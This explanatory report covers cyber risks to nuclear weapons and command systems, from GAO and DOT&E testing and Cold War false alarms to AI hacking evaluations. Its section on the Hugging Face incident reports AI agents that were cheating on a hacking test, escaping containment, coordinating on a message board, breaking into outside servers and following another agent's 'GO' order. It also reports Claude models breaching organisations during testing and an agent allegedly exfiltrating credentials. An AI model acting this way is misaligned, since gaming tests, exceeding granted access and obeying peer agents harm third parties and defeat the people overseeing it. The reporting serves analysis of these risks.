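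The reply is convincing if the attacker is a government, since foreign spies have copied American military files for decades. The objection is stronger if the attacker is a lone amateur, but an amateur can still look up a default password, and several teams defeated security controls with free software from the internet. Some of the officials who told GAO their systems were secure had never had them tested. Officials at one agency could only produce a list of the security measures they had installed.

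GAO thinks the tests understate the problem. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Teams in a hurry look for the easiest way in and leave other flaws undiscovered. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally ignored specialised equipment such as industrial control systems, which can run a ship's engines. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. One team couldn't attack a contractor's network that the weapon used, another couldn't attack through classified networks, and a third worked in a laboratory with simulated outside connections. Some weapons had not been tested at all.

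These are good reasons to expect more flaws than the testers found, but weaker reasons to think that an intruder could fire the weapons, because GAO describes no attempt to do so. The tests showed that outsiders could take control of a system's software, at least in the version they attacked and with the access they had. Nobody tested whether a mechanical safety device, a missing code or a second officer would have prevented a launch.

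### Nuclear weapons in the tests

GAO's published report doesn't identify any nuclear weapon among its examples. But *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM* (Borja, 2020), an article in *Science & Global Security*, states that GAO's authors confirmed that the study included nuclear weapon systems. The article doesn't name these systems or say that testers took one over.

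Testers found serious flaws in nearly everything they tested, so any nuclear systems among them probably had some too. But a flaw that threatens a weapon's mission may only stop the weapon from working, which would not help anyone start a war. GAO also concentrated on weapons under development, so its findings provide little evidence about the Minuteman missiles already in silos.

In 2010 President Obama ordered a study of those missiles' cyber vulnerabilities, code-named Red Domino, and its conclusions remain classified. Borja notes that in 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal. In 2017 the board called for an immediate programme to certify the security of nuclear forces and their command systems, covering sabotage, insiders and suppliers as well as remote attacks.

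The US military tests the launch electronics of missiles in their silos by simulating launches up to the point of ignition. Borja treats these tests as checks of reliability. Reliability differs from security, because a missile that reliably launches on a genuine command might also launch on a forged one.

Warheads may be the part of a nuclear weapon system least exposed to hackers. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, a summary of another GAO report, says that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration found in preliminary reviews that current warheads, being old, contain little information technology at risk. Newer warheads, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. This is the officials' judgement of their own weapons, and it covers only the warheads.

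The command network is much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and says that the Pentagon is replacing many elements of the network. Age gives some protection to old equipment with few outside connections, and replacing that equipment removes the protection. Whether replacement makes the network safer depends on whether engineers build security into the new systems, which costs far less than adding it later.

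### What has changed since 2018

Between 2014 and 2018, the Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents on weapon cybersecurity, including rules it lacked when it designed the weapons in GAO's study. GAO warned that these would take years to have an effect, since some of the most important applied mainly to new programmes. A later GAO report found progress, but contracts in the programmes it reviewed either left out cybersecurity requirements or stated them unclearly, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that some of the most expensive programmes were delaying their milestones again, which keeps older designs in service for longer.

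The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), publishes results every year. In an early sign of improvement, it reported that red teams sometimes found it harder to get in, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. But DOT&E doubted that defences were improving as fast as foreign attackers. *Cyber Assessments*, its summary for the 2019 financial year, said its red teams were falling further behind hostile states, so a system that keeps out the Pentagon's testers may still be open to a foreign intelligence service.

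In the 2022 financial year, DOT&E wrote that years of its assessments supported assuming that enemies had already breached the Pentagon's networks. It also reported that its red teams were short of people and money. The following year, DOT&E found that relatively simple attacks using radio signals had disrupted critical missions. GAO had warned in 2018 that attackers could get into weapons with no internet connection through their radio and radar receivers, and that programme officials tended to overlook these receivers.

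The newest figures look better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning roughly that they could keep working under enemy attack, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Two of the other six were partly survivable and four were not, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

This could be real progress, but 12 systems is a small sample. If the true rate were still 30%, a random 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. Survivability also covers threats other than hacking, and the mix of weapons changes from year to year. DOT&E still reports that its work is limited because testers may not attack some networks and subsystems. It also lacked the data to judge whether Cyber Command's own main collection of systems could keep working under a cyberattack.

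Much less is public about nuclear command. DOT&E carried out special assessments of it in the 2019 financial year. Two years later, its teams took part in two Strategic Command exercises, Global Thunder and Global Lightning, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined whether the United States could still command its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack, but it is classified and the office released no redacted version.

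In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an audit of how effectively the Pentagon reduces cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The announcement contains no findings.

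## What AI agents have broken into

People planned every attack described so far. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can now do much of the same work alone. In July 2026 hundreds of them attacked another company's servers, although nobody had told them to. No published account describes an AI agent reaching a weapon or a nuclear command system. The closest reported case is an agent that ran for about two months on an unclassified Pentagon network, and it got there because a contractor gave it a login.

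### Simulated attacks

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, directed it to attack a simulated company network. The attack took 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

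AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a month later a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The sample is small enough that, if the two versions of Mythos were equally good, luck alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five.

The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress than its other result. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The network concentrates on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. An intruder has to control these computers to command a machine, which is the last of the four levels of intrusion. The April version of Mythos got stuck earlier, in the network's ordinary office computers.

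AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to show the limit of its ability.

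AISI's simulated networks lacked the defenders and intrusion-detection software that a defended military network would have. Models also faced no penalty for triggering alerts, whereas an attacker who set off an alarm on a military network would risk losing access. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

The models also started with access to the network. For a nuclear system this is probably the biggest difference, because an air gap is meant to deny intruders that access. An agent that can take over a network from inside still needs somebody or something to put it there.

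Some real weapon systems may be less well defended than this comparison suggests. In one test that GAO reviewed, operators ignored the intruder alarm, and setting off an alarm does little to hinder a model if nobody responds.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

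OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated "High". A model rated "Critical", the next level up, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests on browsers and operating systems. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

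OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for power can help sell a model. But because of the classification, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use the most advanced hacking abilities.

When OpenAI tried to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other filters would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve.

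Neither condition for the Critical level mentions weapons. A model that can break into a well-protected browser could help someone attack any organisation that uses that browser, including a defence ministry. But the classification does not show that the model could reach a missile's launch controls, and OpenAI does not claim that it could.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known intrusion by AI agents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online anyway, exchanged messages on an improvised board and searched other companies' computers for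 answers.

On 9 July an agent gained control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Over the following days agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a computer cluster there. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

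Outsiders have checked part of this account. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

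The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read the evaluation's public description and concluded that the answer would not count unless they had reached it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so days of attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

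The computer in *WarGames* also attacks real systems to win a game. Its programmers had connected it to missiles, while OpenAI's agents reached research computers, a customer's application and a company that stores datasets. The agents read data, ran their own programs and took control of servers, but they did not control any weapon.

An agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, though it had no authority to give the order. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals they received from other agents. Missile crews have codes for checking where an order came from, but these agents had no comparable check on messages from one another.

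Anthropic's tests also went wrong, as OpenAI's had. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reported that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security evaluations, each in a different way, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

OpenAI now says its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It also simulated the situation, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the tests covered one kind of temptation in a setting OpenAI designed after learning what had gone wrong. The company also expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and their owners may not use similar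 safeguards.

### An agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had been running inside the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* summarises the story. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system that several intelligence agencies used. The employee wanted the agent to write code and set up cloud servers, and gave it an administrator login. It ran for two months before anyone identified it.

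WIRED's sources said the agent appeared to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said a thorough, independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but would not say who had investigated. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that the company also left unclear whether it was denying that the connection took place. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks.

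If the story is true, the agent used access that a person had given it and did not break in. The network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet and carries unclassified material, some of it restricted. The Pentagon keeps secret and top-secret material on two other networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, which are air-gapped from the outside. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered either of those two.

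The air gap would not remove every danger, because the Pentagon often tests software on NIPRNet before moving it to the classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then act maliciously on a secret network. Nobody has reported that this happened, but it is another way an insider could unknowingly carry hostile code across an air gap, as somebody at Natanz probably did with Stuxnet.

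### From Mythos to nuclear arsenals

Thomas Fraise, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen and Sciences Po in Paris, has made the most direct argument that these models threaten nuclear arsenals. His paper *Hacker la bombe ?* ("Hacking the bomb?") describes nuclear policy as a series of bets about the distant future. Governments bet that fear of retaliation will always deter their enemies, and that they will always have the skill and luck to prevent accidental explosions. They also bet, usually without saying so, that their arsenals contain no computer flaw that an attacker could use to disrupt them. Fraise thinks Mythos shows how much the odds on this last bet can change over the decades that states plan to keep their weapons.

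Fraise cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos turned flaws into working attacks 72.4% of the time, but points out that the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate. AISI's independent tests show that the model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, though they don't confirm that figure.

The strongest support for Fraise is the age of some of the flaws that Mythos found. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, former American officials Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer discuss a 27-year-old bug in open-source software used around the world. Millions of automated tests had missed it. Sulmeyer recalled that when he spoke to one of the original developers, "it was just silence on the other end", because everyone had assumed the code was secure. Buchanan advises Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge of the model, but a bug that old is hard to dismiss. Engineers who have trusted a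 nuclear system's software for decades could be wrong in the same way.

The Defense Science Board found gaps in inspections of the American arsenal, which already made it doubtful that any arsenal was free of flaws. Mythos and Astra reduce the time and money needed to find flaws, at least for an attacker who can examine the software.

That condition protects nuclear systems more than it protects browsers. Anyone can download a browser and have a model search it for weeks. The software in a missile silo is secret and runs on unusual equipment, so an outside attacker's model has nothing to search. But spies could steal the code, and a model might then find flaws in it much sooner than experts, who once needed years of study. Few outsiders have ever examined the code, so it may also contain simple mistakes that the makers of a popular browser would have fixed long ago.

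Modernisation reduces this protection. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that nuclear weapons and the aircraft and missiles that carry them become more vulnerable as they rely more on computers and networks. Its example is the F4 version of France's Rafale bomber, which will be heavily networked.

An air gap also limits what an agent can do once it has found a flaw. The agents that attacked Hugging Face succeeded by spending days trying things, seeing what happened and sharing the results. They could not do this across an air gap. The attacker would have to prepare a program in advance and hope that it worked unaided on equipment the attacker had never touched. A capable model might shorten the years of preparation that Stuxnet took, but it would still need detailed knowledge of the target and somebody to carry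 the program in.

An agent that broke in would still have to deceive the launch officers or the people who advise the president, because it could not turn the officers' keys itself.

Defenders have the same models, and a government can also give a model the full source code of its own weapons to search for flaws. An outsider would have to steal the code first. Anthropic gave Mythos first to a small group of large technology companies, and OpenAI plans to expand defenders' access to Astra's hacking abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding flaws. The Pentagon may be slower to benefit from Anthropic's models, since WIRED reported that it bars its staff from using Claude.

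Finding a flaw is also much quicker than fixing it. ChinaTalk's guests expect repairing critical infrastructure to become a nightmare as models find more flaws. The problem is worse for weapons than for most infrastructure because testing a single fix can take months, during which an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw. For systems that change slowly, better models could therefore help attackers first, even if defenders eventually gain more.

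Fraise's bet is about flaws that would stop an arsenal from working. Exploiting one would leave missiles in their silos, as nearly all the reported sabotage by governments does. An expert interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear dangers, considered the theft of secrets by far the biggest cyber risk to nuclear systems. The expert also thought terrorists could more easily start or worsen a crisis than hack their way to a launch.

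Disabling attacks could still make war more likely. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, before Mythos appeared, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the fear that AI could let one country disable another's command networks. They argued that even if AI never undermined deterrence, it could make the nuclear world far more dangerous by encouraging riskier postures and forcing leaders to respond in too little time. A government that suspects, even wrongly, that its missiles have a hidden flaw may feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis, before an enemy can exploit it.

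## Computer faults in nuclear warning and control

In November 1979, more than three years before *WarGames*, NORAD's own test software filled its screens with a false Soviet attack. A faulty chip sent false attack warnings to other command posts twice in June 1980. Soviet and Russian officers have also faced false warnings. In 2010, an American base lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. No computer fault is publicly known to have launched a nuclear weapon.

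### How the American system sorts its alarms

Warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Ground radars then track the object itself, so a real attack should appear on two kinds of sensor that work in different ways. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of emergency telephone call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to examine odd data. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers. The third level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

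In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, plus 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went to the second level of conference, and none had ever reached the third. Computers caused two of these alarms. The other two came from a radar that reported a falling rocket body as a missile, and from a Soviet training launch that briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

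The radar mistook the rocket body for a missile on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote that day in his memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had reported "with high confidence" a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

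### A simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, by the National Security Archive's count. The same attack appeared at NORAD, the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the attack had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the flying command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

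The test data ran for three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Its commander, General James Hartinger, wrote four months later that he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion.

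NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests but been refused the money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev had reason to worry, because Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might have put their own on alert in response. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction the following year, an American defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own country's.

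### The 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a failing chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens also showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other command posts.

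Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers matched no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pacific forces' flying command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and they produced another false warning of an attack. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote to Carter in July that the chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

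Besides fixing the chip, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a display of the data it was sending out. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

The date of the best-known story about these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, put it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely,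 because that alarm began at about the hour Gates gave and 2,200 looks like an error by a chip that wrote 2s over zeros, although 250 does not.

### Two alarms in Moscow

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported missiles on their way from the United States, five of them according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the satellite command centre, had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither the radars nor a visual check showed a launch. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off clouds set off the alarm.

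*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt the common claim that Petrov saved the world. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for it. Even then, the leadership would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough.

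At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs. Petrov still needed courage to contradict the alarm. The satellites' designers were proud that a computer, not a person, decided whether a signal was a launch. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and he could not have known either.

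Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents about such accidents are available. His argument that Petrov was not the only barrier to war is convincing, but the alarm still carried some risk. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would not have found the preliminary command especially hard to issue, since it launched nothing, but issuing it would have removed a barrier during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

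The equipment worked in the 1995 alarm. On 25 January, Russian radars detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway, and the radar operators feared it was a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system was activated. The leaders did not order a strike, and within minutes it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

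In the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of accidental nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) rank the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm as more serious than Petrov's. They compare Petrov's alarm to an American threat assessment conference, and the Norwegian rocket alarm to a missile attack conference, the level at which a leader has to decide whether to retaliate. They know of no American alarm that has reached that level.

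### The minutes available

A missile from a nearby submarine would land in about 15 minutes, and detecting the attack, holding the conference and sending out an order would use up most of that time. Brzezinski understood that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide. Blair put the time at three to six minutes in a 2017 New York Times article, a copy of which is in Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*.

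Barrett and colleagues used earlier researchers' estimates of how long leaders would have to make an informed decision if they wanted to fire before the enemy's missiles landed. For an attack with land-based missiles, the best guess is about 20 minutes for the United States and 16 for Russia. For an attack from submarines, the best guess for American leaders is a little over three minutes, though they might have none. Russian leaders would have almost no time, at most one minute.

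During the 1979 false alarm, NORAD took eight minutes to reach a confident assessment. If the false data had shown only missiles launched from submarines near the coast, a president who wanted to fire before they landed might have had to decide before that assessment arrived. NORAD's officers could have told the president early on that they suspected a false alarm, but the president would have had to decide before they were confident.

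### Missiles that lost contact with their crews

On 23 October 2010 a launch control centre at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said that the public was never in danger and that the crews had isolated the fault themselves (Cronk, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, 2010). Early reports blamed a power failure (Arms Control Wonk, *Out of Control*, 2010), but the Air Force traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card in an underground computer.

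The public debate was mostly about whether the United States could still have fought a nuclear war, but Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* argued that the loss of safeguards mattered more. Blair similarly pointed out that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's order, but also could not have seen whether somebody else was trying to fire them. Officials thought hackers might have cut the links, and the worry reached the White House.

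President Obama was not satisfied with the explanation and ordered a search for similar weaknesses. According to Blair's article, which cites unnamed officials involved, investigators found that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' flight guidance. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. An attacker could have used this flaw to disable missiles, but not to launch them. Blair may be describing the classified Red Domino study.

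John Rubel, a Pentagon official during the Minuteman's development, wrote about the missile's original launch arrangements in his 2008 memoir, *Doomsday Delayed*. According to the publisher's description, the design invited an unauthorised or accidental launch of tens or even hundreds of missiles, with little or no warning. In a more specific version of the story, stray electrical pulses could have imitated the launch signal. The description doesn't mention pulses, so it supports the claim that the design was dangerous, but not that explanation of how a launch might have started. No such launch happened, but either way the flaw would have been worse than any false warning, because missiles could have left their silos without anybody having been deceived.

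### Good safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented anything irreversible. Brown promised Carter that, whatever the computers did, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support them, since independent sensors contradicted the screens and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president.

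*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reviews 13 cases, including these four, that it describes as near uses of nuclear weapons. It concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying the rules. Disobedience explains little about these four alarms, because the American officers were following procedures that required them to check, and Petrov reported his judgement up the chain of command.

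GAO was less reassuring than Brown. It told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous. He also thinks that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking why their system let such small errors spread so far.

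Four alarms that ended without a launch are too few to establish how likely such an alarm is to cause a mistaken one. Barrett and colleagues assumed at first that every probability of a mistaken launch after an alarm like the Norwegian one was equally likely. One such alarm without a launch lowers the average estimate only to one in three. If all four alarms counted as equal tests, the same method would give one in six. These figures depend mostly on the starting assumption, and only the Norwegian alarm required a leader to decide, so they shouldn't be taken as the real risk. But even if the chance of a mistaken launch were one in six per alarm, four alarms would pass without one almost half the time.

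The faults were also easier to catch than a deliberate deception might be. The failing chip produced 2s at random, while an intruder would try to show every command post the same believable attack. The test software of 1979 did roughly that, and the sensor data still showed that the attack was false. To prevent this, an intruder would have had to corrupt the sensor data as well as control NORAD's computers, because in 1980 the satellites and the main coastal radar sent their data directly to all four major command posts.

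A crisis would weaken this protection, because a fault that officers would normally dismiss could then count as evidence of an attack. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. In a grave crisis the intelligence might already point to war, so one faulty sensor could be enough for such a report. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

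Odom did not think the warning systems were good enough to justify firing based on their warnings alone, and he advised dropping the option of launching under attack. The government disregarded his advice (National Security Archive, 2019). According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, the United States still keeps its silo missiles ready to launch under attack. Russia may have moved in the same direction. Since 2020, its published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against it as grounds for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig suspects that in practice its commanders would still wait for explosions.

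## Computers given a part in the launch decision

The engineers in *WarGames* deliberately give a computer the power to launch. The Soviet Union came closest to doing this in reality. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on whether a person had to take the last step. No nuclear-armed state admits to letting AI decide on a launch today, and seven of the nine have endorsed some form of human control. Their promises are vaguer about software that advises the people who decide.

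### Perimeter, or Dead Hand

The Soviet General Staff, the country's highest military body, held the codes that unlocked the missiles. This made an unauthorised launch difficult, but a strike on Moscow could leave thousands of working warheads with nobody able to fire them. In the 1970s, Soviet designers began working on a solution they called Perimeter, which became better known as Dead Hand.

Perimeter uses rockets to transmit launch orders by radio. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the website of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the rockets would broadcast the order and its codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet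 missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first missile had relayed the order that fired the second, though the test looked like an ordinary exercise.

The journalist Nicholas Thompson thinks Perimeter's main purpose was to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. In a radio interview that KPBS (2009) published, he described leaders who see an attack on their radars and believe they have ten minutes to retaliate before they die, though the radars might have picked up a flock of geese. Leaders who know that retaliation will happen even if they are dead can wait to find out whether the attack is real. If Thompson is right, Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning, and he believes it made the world safer overall.

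His interviewer found it odd that a state would build such a deterrent and keep it secret. Thompson replied that a system meant to restrain its owners can do so without outsiders knowing about it. He also gave two simpler reasons: the Soviet government was so secretive that it didn't tell its own arms negotiators, and Americans who knew about Perimeter might have found a way to disable or trick it. According to the book chapter, the original plan let the leader switch Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack and cancel it if the warning turned out to be false, which gives his theory some support.

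The chapter lists three conditions for a retaliatory launch without a direct order from the leader. The equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the leader. Sensors that pick up ground tremors and other effects of nuclear explosions must detect such explosions on national territory. The leader must also have already authorised this kind of retaliation, probably early in the conflict. Staff at the central command centre or a reserve one can then launch the missiles with their own codes.

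Thompson describes much the same sequence, except that the power to launch passes to "some junior official in a bunker", who makes the decision. People have a smaller role in Blair's account. Once the General Staff has activated the system, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", seemingly just to look after the machine, and everything else is automatic, including composing the launch order.

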